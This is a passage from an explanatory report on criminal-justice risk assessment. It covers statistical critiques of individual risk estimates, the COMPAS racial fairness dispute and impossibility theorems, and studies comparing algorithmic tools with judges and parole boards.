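Compared with a single new system, the lowest-score rule wrongly predicts recidivism for about 200 fewer people but misses about 77 more recidivists. It had the highest balanced accuracy of the methods Singh and Castillo compared, which included combining the systems' predictions, choosing a system at random for each prisoner and using the highest score. They acknowledge the risk to public safety, but argue that when the consequence is punitive, the institution and not the prisoner should bear the burden of the uncertainty.

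The argument for the rule is strongest for people whose rating would otherwise depend on an arbitrary choice. The improvement in accuracy is a less persuasive reason. The training data lacked non-recidivists from recent years, so the systems tended to predict too much recidivism, and any rule that lowered scores would have corrected some of that error. A higher cut-off for a single system might have had a similar effect on the error rates. The rule's results also depend on how many systems the developer finds, because each extra one can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it. Singh and Castillo did not test how prison staff would use the results, and they warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere.

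### Can a group's rate apply to one person?

Some critics reject any inference from a group to an individual. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) ask how precisely instruments built on groups estimate risk in individual cases, when officials use them for "life-and-death decisions". They were defending a calculation, published the same year, that seemed to show that these individual estimates have almost no precision.

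Imrey and Dawid, both statisticians, set out the calculation and explain what is wrong with it. It concerned two instruments, one of them the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts people into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people, or 35 per cent, committed another violent act. Because 116 is a fairly small sample, the true rate for everyone with such scores could be somewhat different. A 95 per cent *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. It is a range found by a method that captures the true rate in 95 of every 100 samples. Wilson's formula, a standard method from 1927, gives the limits as

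(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96. For the fifth category the range is 27 to 44 per cent. Hart and his colleagues then replaced 116 with 1, to represent a single person, and obtained a range of 3 to 91 per cent. They concluded that such margins made the results for individuals "virtually meaningless".

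Imrey and Dawid show how the range widens as *n* falls while the observed rate stays at 13 per cent.

| People in the calculation | 95% range |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12.8% to 13.2% |
| 107 | 8% to 21% |
| 50 | 6% to 25% |
| 10 | 3% to 44% |
| 5 | 2% to 56% |
| 1 | 0% to 84% |

The last row assumes a sample of one person with a reoffending rate of 13 per cent. The rate for one person can only be 0 or 100 per cent, so the formula cannot be applied. For one toss of a fair coin, the same method gives a range of about 5 to 95 per cent for the chance of heads, although that chance is known to be 50 per cent. The calculation treats uncertainty about what will happen as uncertainty about the probability.

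After critics objected to the formula, Cooke and Michie tried one from linear regression, which predicts quantities that can take any value. Imrey and Dawid reject this as well, because a person either reoffends or does not. They also argue that no formula could produce the range the critics wanted. In one population, everybody might have a 60 per cent risk of violence, while in another, 60 per cent of people are certain to be violent and the rest never will be. If two people are picked at random from either population, there is a 36 per cent chance that both turn out violent, a 48 per cent chance that only one does and a 16 per cent chance that neither does. Researchers who see only one outcome for each person therefore cannot distinguish the two populations, however many people they follow.

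A doctor can estimate one patient's own risk of migraine by counting the weeks with and without an attack, but nobody can release the same prisoner many times under the same conditions and count how often he is violent. Imrey and Dawid therefore distinguish *individual* risk, which would belong to one person alone, from *individualized* risk, which is the rate among people who share that person's recorded characteristics and the only kind that instruments provide.

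Risk instruments can be useful even with a wide margin of error. A board can prevent some violence by treating high-rate and low-rate groups differently, even if it never knows which of its decisions did so. A board that required a precise estimate of each prisoner's own risk would also have to give up clinical judgement, since a psychologist cannot supply one either.

The critics' complaint about the groups is stronger. They found that the ranges for neighbouring VRAG categories overlapped so much that the nine categories supported only three distinct levels of risk. Imrey and Dawid used the steady rise from one category to the next to estimate the rates more precisely, and found five levels by the same standard. More data would separate the categories further, but an agency that prints nine levels of risk based on 618 people claims more precision than it has. A later paper by Hart and Cooke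 reported wide ranges for an instrument fitted to only 90 men, 16 of whom had a new sexual offence or investigation recorded. Because the sample was so small, those ranges are good evidence against using small samples but not against instruments in general.

The choice of group is a more lasting difficulty. Suppose 30 per cent of all released prisoners reoffend, 12 per cent of those over 55, and 45 per cent of those with six or more convictions. A man of 58 with seven convictions belongs to all three groups, and each rate is correct. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, calls this the problem of the reference class and finds no unambiguous solution. Adding facts about him narrows the group, but eventually it contains only him, and then there is no rate to calculate.

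Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to the information used. Suppose an instrument correctly gives 100 people a risk of 40 per cent. Someone with better information might correctly give 50 of them a risk of 10 per cent and the other 50 a risk of 70 per cent. Both forecasts are well calibrated, and the more detailed ones average 40 per cent. Dawid argues that anyone who has the better information should use it. For example, a board that knows a prisoner has become physically incapable of violence has no reason to rely on a rate calculated from people who were capable of it. Whether officials generally predict better when they depart from the score is a separate, empirical question.

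The remaining objection is therefore narrower than the original claim, but it affects how officials should read a score. "His risk is 35 per cent" sounds like a measurement of the man, but the figure is the rate of violence among other people who resembled him in the facts someone chose to record. Imrey and Dawid trace much of the confusion to such phrases. They also accept that people may object to heavy reliance on these rates for reasons other than accuracy. A prisoner can agree that 35 in every 100 people with his score were violent and still argue that the state should not hold him for what they did. A larger sample would make the 35 per cent more precise without addressing his objection.

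## Can the errors be equal across racial groups?

Usually they cannot. If two groups have different base rates, no realistic instrument can give a high score the same meaning in both groups and also make errors equally often in both. Several researchers proved versions of this in 2016 and 2017, during a dispute about COMPAS in which both sides had correct figures.

### The Broward County dispute

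In 2016 the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, gave ProPublica journalists the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people. The journalists matched the scores with court and jail records and kept only the bail assessments, because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing court, and treated scores of 5 to 10, labeled medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

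| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: arrested again | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the instrument was biased against Black defendants.

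Northpointe (now Equivant), which sold COMPAS, replied that people with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. ProPublica's own counts support this, since the last row of the table shows 63 and 59 per cent. A separate reply by Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, who helped develop the PSA, found that COMPAS was well calibrated for both groups.

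Raising ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics thought was too low, makes the racial gap in false positive rates larger in relative terms. When the journalists counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high, the rates were 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a more damaging error in the data. The journalists had dropped people with less than two years of records if they had no new arrest, but had kept recidivists with equally short records. Correcting this lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so ProPublica's main finding survives, but the positive predictive value would fall from 61 to about 52 per cent, given the published error rates for all defendants.

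Northpointe's standard also has a weakness, because calibration alone does not show that the developer made a reasonable effort to distinguish between people within a group. A tool that gave every Black defendant a risk of 51 per cent and every white defendant 39 per cent would be perfectly calibrated in each group, but few people would call it fair.

### Where the two claims collide

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the equation that connects the two sides' figures. Take a group of *N* people with a base rate of *p*. The number of reoffenders is *pN*, and the instrument places a share (1 − FNR) of them in the high band, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every reoffender in that band there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. If the PPV is 60 per cent, for instance, there are 40 false positives for every 60 reoffenders. The number of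 false positives is therefore

*pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is the earlier PPV formula, rearranged. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent.

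| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| – in the high band | 300 | 240 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| – in the high band | 200 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

A ten-point gap in the base rate has produced a 13-point gap in the false positive rate, although the other two measures are the same for both groups. When those two measures are equal, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates are also equal or the high band contains no false positives.

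Unequal base rates forced some imbalance in error rates between the groups in Broward County, but the equation alone did not determine the size of that imbalance or how it was split between false positives and false negatives. If COMPAS had missed 28 per cent of white reoffenders, as it did of Black reoffenders, with the same white base rate and PPV, the white false positive rate would have been 32 per cent instead of 23.

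A developer can choose which measure to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculates that if Black defendants had the same false positive rate and PPV as white defendants, their false negative rate would rise to around 70 per cent. She thinks it may be preferable in some cases to let the PPV differ instead, for example by using a separate cut-off for each group. In the invented groups, false positive rates of 30 per cent and false negative rates of 40 per cent would give PPVs of 67 and 57 per cent. "High risk" would then mean different things for different races, and with separate cut-offs, two people with the same score could receive different labels because of their race.

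Leaving the error rates unequal also does harm, which falls on people who would not have reoffended. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of anyone with a medium or high score. With ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who do not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants. Chouldechova ran a more detailed version of this exercise, applying approximate Pennsylvania sentencing ranges to the Broward defendants. She found longer average sentences for Black defendants at all but the most serious level of charge, where there were few cases. The sentences were hypothetical and the scores came from bail, so the number of months is a poor guide to the gap in any real court. The equation applies equally to bail, sentencing and parole.

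### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's result concerns a single cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for instruments that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
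- People who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the predicted risks in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend. Ten people with a risk of 40 per cent, for example, contribute four to the total, and four of them reoffend. Let *x* be the average score of the non-reoffenders and *y* the average score of the reoffenders. Then

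(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

and so *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). If reoffenders have an average score of 60 per cent, non-reoffenders must average 40 per cent in a group with a base rate of 50 per cent, but 27 per cent in a group with a base rate of 40 per cent. The same *x* and *y* can satisfy the equation for two different base rates only if *y* is 100 per cent and *x* is zero, which means that the instrument predicts perfectly.

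All three conditions can therefore hold only if the instrument is perfect or the base rates are equal. With equal base rates, giving everyone the same score would meet the conditions but be useless. Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that an instrument can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Real instruments, with AUCs around 0.7, are far from perfect.

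The theorem assumes very little about how risk is estimated. It applies to simple points systems, random forests and a parole commissioner's own estimates, so it would still apply if the instrument were abandoned. It also applies whether or not race is among the predictors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that risk instruments leave race out but typically include age, and that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants.

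Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different risks in different racial groups, an official who knows this has a reason to treat people with that score differently by race. They do not recommend which condition to give up, but their point is a good argument for keeping calibration where a parole board reads the score as a probability. The argument is weaker where the score triggers a fixed penalty, because nobody interprets the score and the people it wrongly flags receive the penalty.

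### What does the base-rate gap measure?

Both results take the recorded outcomes as given. The Broward County data recorded new arrests, which are an imperfect proxy for new offences, so the gap between 51 and 39 per cent could reflect differences in behaviour, policing, or both.

A fairly modest difference in policing would be enough to produce the gap in recorded reoffending. Suppose 60 per cent of each group reoffended and police arrested nobody by mistake. Arresting 86 per cent of the Black reoffenders and 66 per cent of the white reoffenders would give the recorded rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite evidence of larger differences, including one estimate that American police are more than twice as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person for an offence. They also cite survey data in which Black people account for about 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users but 29 per cent of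 drug arrests. Detection can be uneven because most crimes go unsolved. In the FBI figures that Chouldechova quotes, police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes.

However, these figures describe the general population, while the base rates that matter here are those of people already facing a charge. Drug arrests may also be a poor guide to other offences. In ProPublica's data, police arrested 13.9 per cent of Black defendants and 9.1 per cent of white defendants for a new violent offence within two years. The ratio between the groups is larger than for arrests in general, even though police probably have less freedom to ignore a robbery than marijuana possession. This suggests that drug enforcement does not explain the whole gap, but it does not rule out bias in violent arrests or show how much of the gap reflects a difference in offending.

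If the two groups actually reoffended at the same rate, a perfect record of offences would remove the conflict between the theorem's three conditions. Even with equal reoffending rates, COMPAS could be well calibrated for arrests and still overstate Black defendants' risk of reoffending relative to white defendants'.

### Criminal history and the federal tools

The same problem affects the facts that go into a score. In *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp studied about 34,000 federal offenders assessed with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which helps probation officers decide how closely to supervise people. Black offenders scored higher on average, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). In Broward County, the gap in COMPAS scores was nearly twice as large by the same measure. Skeem and Lowenkamp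 attributed 66 per cent of the federal gap to criminal history and concluded that the instrument was not biased, because criminal history was not simply a stand-in for race.

Their result is good evidence that a score on this instrument predicts arrest about equally well for Black and white offenders. It is weaker evidence that the scores reflect behaviour. As Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object, policing affects both past and future arrests, so comparing the two cannot reveal uneven policing. Lowenkamp also worked for the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which developed the instrument.

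Another correctional tool, the LSI-R, has shown gaps like those in COMPAS. ProPublica describes a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of its use on 532 men in a work-release programme. The tool wrongly classified 42.7 per cent of Black men as high risk, compared with 27.7 per cent of white men and 25 per cent of Hispanic men. The sample was small, but these men were serving sentences, so their situation was closer to parole than that of the people in the Broward data.

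Congress made racial neutrality a formal test for PATTERN, the instrument the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to assess prisoners. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year and publish the results. The department's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3, which is high for this field. The fourth report in the series, *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), adds information on individual items by race and ethnic group. This information can help identify the main source of a disparity, such as past convictions.

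PATTERN could rank people well within every racial group and still overestimate one group's risk, so a high AUC is not evidence of neutrality. "Neutral" can mean equal calibration or equal error rates, and a tool generally can't have both if base rates differ, so a reviewer has to say which standard it met. Outside checks would also help. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) tested PATTERN's racial and ethnic neutrality for an academic journal, but Labrecque and Hester were also the consultants on the official fourth review.

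### Women and men

Even calibration can fail between men and women. ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of men with high COMPAS scores in Broward County reoffended within two years of their assessment, compared with 47.5 per cent of women. An official who treated a high score as equivalent for both sexes would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe had a separate version of the test for women, but the county did not use it. Early research on the federal probation instrument found a similar pattern, with adequate calibration by race but not by sex.

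The usual explanation is that the instrument gives women the same scores as men with similar records, even though those men reoffend more often. The remedy is to include sex as a predictor or build separate scales for women and men. This makes it hard to defend a general rule that a fair instrument must ignore group membership. But the direction of the correction depends on the population, since in Catalonia women had the higher recidivism rate.

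Correcting the calibration would not equalise the errors between men and women. Where men have the higher base rate, a well-calibrated instrument will tend to give them the higher false positive rate, for the same reason as in the racial comparison. Few people have campaigned against this. One possible reason is that the racial gap in arrests may result from unfair treatment. If so, the cause of a difference in base rates matters as much as its effect on the error rates.

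### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Making error rates equal across racial groups usually makes predictions of arrest less accurate. Critics say this harms the public because officials release more people who go on to offend. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that the critics overstate the harm.

They first ask whether race itself affects COMPAS scores. Comparing people with similar recorded characteristics, they find scores 12 to 19 per cent higher for Black people than for others. Chouldechova had earlier found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after she allowed for age, sex, past offences and the current charge. Neither result proves that COMPAS responds to race itself, because the software uses answers that are missing from the Broward records.

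Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that a standard model trained on the Broward records increased the racial disparity. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the records, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe the records as COMPAS's training data, but the records contain scores that COMPAS had already produced. The model seems to have learned to reproduce COMPAS's ratings, so its results are weak evidence about what COMPAS did with the data its developers used.

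They then compared their most accurate model with one that classified Black people and others as high risk at nearly the same rate, and checked both against new arrests over two years. The article uses "false positive" in two opposite senses, so the labels below follow its explanation of these results.

| | Most accurate model | Equal-rate model |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high, not arrested again: Black people | 63 | 2 |
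| Rated high, not arrested again: others | 27 | 1 |
| Rated low, arrested again: Black people | 107 | 250 |
| Rated low, arrested again: others | 124 | 171 |
| All errors | 321 | 424 |

The equal-rate model wrongly flagged 87 fewer people but missed 190 more who were later arrested. Since it wrongly flagged almost nobody, it probably rated very few people as high risk, and a higher threshold might have had much the same effect.

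Measured by arrests, then, fairness did make outcomes worse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that arrests are the wrong measure. A judge or board wants to prevent crime, particularly violence, and releasing someone who is later arrested for drug possession may have been reasonable. If arrest records exaggerate the risk of Black defendants, a constraint that lowers their scores could even make the instrument better at predicting offences.

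This argument is a coherent response to the impossibility results, but it does not refute them. The theorem holds for any outcome, including actual offending. The conflict disappears only if the true base rates are equal, and a fairness constraint improves accuracy only if it removes about as much measured risk as policing added. Requiring equal rates of high-risk ratings would be the right correction if the groups offended equally, but too large if part of the gap reflected a real difference in offending. Because reliable figures exist only for arrests, critics cannot show how much crime a fairness constraint would cause, and nobody can show that it would cause none.

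Their other argument is stronger. It relies on the Rashomon effect, which Emily Black and colleagues, whom they cite, call *model multiplicity*. If some of the equally accurate models have smaller racial gaps, an agency can choose one of them with little or no loss of accuracy, much as Singh and Castillo selected their 78 systems. This can remove disparities that don't follow arithmetically from unequal base rates. To remove the rest, the agency would also have to let a high score mean different things for different groups.

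An agency could also predict only violent offences, which would be closer to what officials want to prevent and less affected by drug policing. But violent arrests are rare, so developers would have fewer cases to learn from and most high ratings would be wrong. In Broward County, about four in five defendants with a medium or high score for violence, both Black and white, had no new violent arrest within two years.

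## Do the instruments predict better than judges and parole boards?

Instruments usually predict at least as well as people in tests on past cases, and often better when the outcome is rare or the file is long. The evidence is more mixed for judges and parole boards at work. In a randomised trial of a bail instrument, following its recommendations would have meant demanding bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did.

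### A decision is not a forecast

A judge may send a man with a low risk score to prison to punish him, so the decision does not necessarily mean the judge misjudged his risk. Likewise, a parole board may refuse to release a prisoner because of his crime, even if it thinks he is harmless. Researchers can see these decisions, but not the forecasts behind them or the decision-makers' other aims, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the *omitted payoff* problem. Researchers also cannot see what people in custody would have done if free, which is known as the selective labels problem.

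Bail is easier to study than sentencing or parole, because in some places the judge may consider little besides the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested. In a laboratory, researchers can ask people only for forecasts, about defendants whose later conduct is already known, but this task is much simpler than a judge's.

### Lay people against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, recruited 400 people online, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. Since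 48 per cent of the defendants had a new arrest, predicting that no one would be rearrested would have been right 52 per cent of the time.

Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism* reports that pooling the participants' answers about each defendant raised their accuracy to 67 per cent. COMPAS has 137 features, but a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions also reached 67 per cent. This is a strong argument against paying for a complicated secret instrument when a simple public one would do, but it doesn't support unaided judgement, because the two-factor formula is also an instrument.

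The experiment also made the task easier than a judge's by telling participants after every answer whether they had been right. A judge may never find out what became of a defendant. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without this feedback in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). Across four sets of cases, 645 participants gave 32,250 predictions as probabilities, which the researchers converted to yes or no at 50 per cent. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the two sets from Broward County. For participants with feedback, it counts only their last ten answers, after they had had time to learn.

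| | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression on the same facts | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting no arrest for anyone | 52% | 89% |

When about half the defendants had a new arrest, people predicted nearly as accurately as COMPAS. For violent arrests, people without feedback were far less accurate than a blanket prediction of no arrests. They overestimated the risk even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them the base rate. Feedback corrected much of this by making participants less inclined to predict an arrest. COMPAS and the regression only matched the blanket prediction, so their 89 per cent accuracy is no evidence that they could identify who would be arrested for violence.

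The study used the other two sets of cases, from people assessed with the LSI-R, to test whether more information helps. Some participants saw only each person's age, sex and past arrests. Others saw the person's age and sex with descriptions of ten LSI-R factors, such as drinking, employment and companions. The extra information did little to improve the participants' predictions, but it helped the regression model rank people by risk more accurately.

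One of these groups was 1,954 people on probation, 9 per cent of whom went back to custody. When participants with the fuller descriptions ranked them by risk, the riskier half contained 58 per cent of the people who went back, compared with 50 per cent for a random half. The riskier half contained 74 per cent when the LSI-R ranked them and 80 per cent when the regression model did. A probation service that could closely supervise only half its caseload would therefore miss 42 per cent of the people who went back to custody if it relied on the participants' judgement, and 26 per cent if it relied on the LSI-R.

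These participants were not judges, and a professional might know better which facts matter, but their inexperience is unlikely to explain the whole gap. They saw only facts relevant to risk, while a real file also contains lawyers' arguments, victims' statements and other material that can distract. Lin and colleagues also cite studies in which instruments predicted better than judges and correctional officers.

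### How lenient judges fill in the missing outcomes

Many courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges receive similar defendants, but some release more of them than others. Researchers can use these differences to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 700 |
| Released and missed court | 180 | 110 |
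| Held | 100 | 300 |

If the lenient judge had released everyone, between 180 and 280 defendants would have missed court, depending on how many of the 100 she held would have done so. The strict judge has a similar caseload, so the same range applies to him. Of the defendants he released, 110 missed court, so between 70 and 170 of the 300 he held would have done so, or 23 to 57 per cent. Without the lenient judge for comparison, the range would have been 0 to 100 per cent.

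A researcher can use the same cases to test an instrument against the strict judge. The researcher takes the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record, and uses the instrument to choose the 200 with the highest scores. If 85 of those 200 missed court, then 95 of the remaining 700 did. Holding the 200 as well would have left 700 people free, the same number the strict judge released, with 95 missed hearings instead of 110.

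The method does not support firm conclusions about people whom even the most lenient judges hold. It also assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at noticing things that are missing from the data. If the lenient judge chose her first 100 unusually well, the researcher would credit the instrument with her skill.

A 2018 study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and others, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges in this way in New York City. The researchers trained a decision-tree program of the same type as CatBoost, then simulated its use in place of the judges. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges had held, they tried a range of assumptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the program could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly means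 failing to appear in court. A city could not have achieved both reductions in full at the same time.

The study also suggests that judges give too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor, and they tended to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious. Stricter judges held additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest. A parole board may make a similar mistake if it predicts a prisoner's behavior mainly from the crime that put him in prison, though the size of the New York gains would not carry over to parole.

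### Which judges make mistakes

The simulation pooled all the judges and assumed they had the same aims and noticed the same things. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used the New York data to examine judges one at a time, with weaker assumptions. He looked for decisions that no reasonable weighing of harms could explain.

Suppose a judge detains 300 people with one kind of record, and comparison with a lenient judge shows that at most 57 per cent of them would have missed court if released. She releases people with another kind of record, and 65 per cent of them miss court. If her only aim is to make defendants appear, she should have detained the second group before the first. Neither her overall strictness nor anything she noticed in the courtroom can explain this.

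At least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind, and the others may have made mistakes that the test could not detect. Rambachan's 2022 working paper adds that the judges responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and high-risk defendants, so their mistakes were concentrated at the two extremes of risk.

Replacing the judges with a formula only in those cases would have done at least as well as leaving the decisions to them. On the paper's measure, which combines missed hearings with the number of people in jail, the worst-case result improved by up to 20 per cent. Replacing the judges in every case had ambiguous effects, and under some weightings of jail against missed hearings, the worst-case result was up to 25 per cent worse than the judges' own decisions. This analysis is a better guide to policy than the pooled simulation because it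 identifies where a formula is likely to help.

Rambachan's test assumes that some facts, such as a history of missed hearings, affect only the judge's view of risk. If every fact could also affect what the judge wants to achieve, any pattern of decisions could be rational, and no one could prove a mistake. The assumption would usually fail at sentencing, because a judge may properly give a longer sentence for past convictions as punishment, regardless of what they predict.

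### A trial in which the judge did better

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings at which the judge would see the PSA's scores and recommendation. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests to compare the judge's own decisions with always following the recommendation.

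The comparison depends on the cases where the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation. The 2024 version of the paper includes the counts for the 943 cases the judge decided without seeing the PSA.

| | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge requires cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In 659 cases the judge and the PSA agreed, so they were right or wrong together. In another 195, the judge gave a signature bond against the PSA's recommendation, and the records show whether police later arrested the defendant. Only the 89 cases in the lower left, where the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge didn't give one, are uncertain, because nobody knows whether police would have arrested those defendants on a signature bond.

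Suppose police arrested a quarter of the 195, the rate for the whole sample. The PSA would have been right about 49 of them and the judge about 146, putting the judge ahead by 97. Even if none of the other 89 would have been arrested on a signature bond, making the judge wrong about all of them, he would still be ahead by 8. If the arrest rate among the 195 were higher, either the judge or the PSA could be ahead. The researchers used both halves of the trial to narrow the uncertainty.

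They found that the PSA's recommendations would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge's decisions, meaning people required to pay cash bail who would not have been arrested on a signature bond. The difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant. Whether the judge did better overall depends on how much each error matters. The evidence favoured the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest. At lower ratios the evidence was inconclusive, and it did not favour the PSA at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. In the 2024 version, the PSA also made more errors overall for missed hearings and violent arrests.

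The trial does not show that the PSA ranks people by risk less accurately than the judge does. The recommendation comes from a local formula that combines the scores with other factors such as the county's resources. The formula recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of the 943 cases, while the judge required it in 25 per cent. A rule that recommends cash bail more often will usually produce more false positives, however well it ranks people. The New York simulation avoided this problem by holding either the jailing rate or the crime rate constant. If Dane County had raised its cut-off until the PSA recommended cash bail as often as the judge required it, the gap might have narrowed or disappeared.

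An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), concluded that the PSA's recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a county considers missed hearings and new crimes very harmful. It also raised the possibility that decisions to lock people up are too severe with or without the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model that newer models have since surpassed. Like the PSA's recommendations, Llama 3's produced more false positives than the judge's decisions.

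### What only people see

The best argument for human judgement is that people notice things the instrument does not record. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined how much such information affects judges' decisions in Harris County, Texas. Simple rules based on the recorded data explained most decisions, but 2 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on the judge, did not fit. The researchers read the hearing records and forms for a sample of these exceptions and traced every one to an error in the data, a charge in another county that was missing from the dataset, or a detail of the case that the judge mentioned.

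These judges therefore had reasons for departing from their usual practice. The study explains their decisions but does not test whether the extra information made their predictions more accurate. An instrument could also use some of that information. A better database would include a charge in the next county, for example, though not a defendant's tone of voice.

The New York study offers some evidence that the impressions judges form at hearings do not always improve their decisions. When the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of defendants' behavior, following the model reduced crime more than following the judges. The model could reproduce a judge's usual response to a certain kind of record, but not the impressions that made one hearing different from another. If those impressions had been mostly useful, removing them should have made the decisions worse.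 Judges probably sometimes learn something important at a hearing, but on average the benefit seems to have been smaller than the harm from irrelevant impressions and inconsistency.

Judges may also use much less of the file than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a rule based on only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5 per cent of the participants. Records from two British courts showed the same pattern. A simple rule can predict well, as Dressel and Farid's formula did, but only if it uses the right facts and the judge applies it consistently.

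### Sentencing in Virginia

A simulation by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, provides more tentative evidence on sentencing. Virginia introduced an instrument in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. In the simulation, if judges had always followed the instrument's recommendations, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but recidivism would have been slightly higher.

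That changes the balance between prison and crime, but it is not clearly a better prediction. The simulation also does not account for selective labels, so the true increase in recidivism may have been larger.

### Parole boards in New York and Georgia

Parole decisions should be easier to test than sentencing decisions, because the court has already set the punishment and researchers can often later observe the prisoners who were refused parole.

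In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2024) studied people released on parole in New York between 2012 and 2015. They combined several machine learning models to predict arrests for any offense and for violent felonies within three years. They estimate, conservatively by their account, that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing either arrest rate if it had released the prisoners with the lowest predicted risk first. Arrests on parole can be observed only for people the board released, a problem called selective labels, so the researchers also checked the predictions on prisoners who were refused parole and left when their sentences expired.

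This is good evidence that the board was holding many low-risk prisoners. It is weaker evidence that board members thought those prisoners were dangerous, because New York's board may also consider the seriousness of the crime. A more accurate instrument would not change a refusal made for that reason. The refused prisoners were also older by the time they left, which may have lowered their risk.

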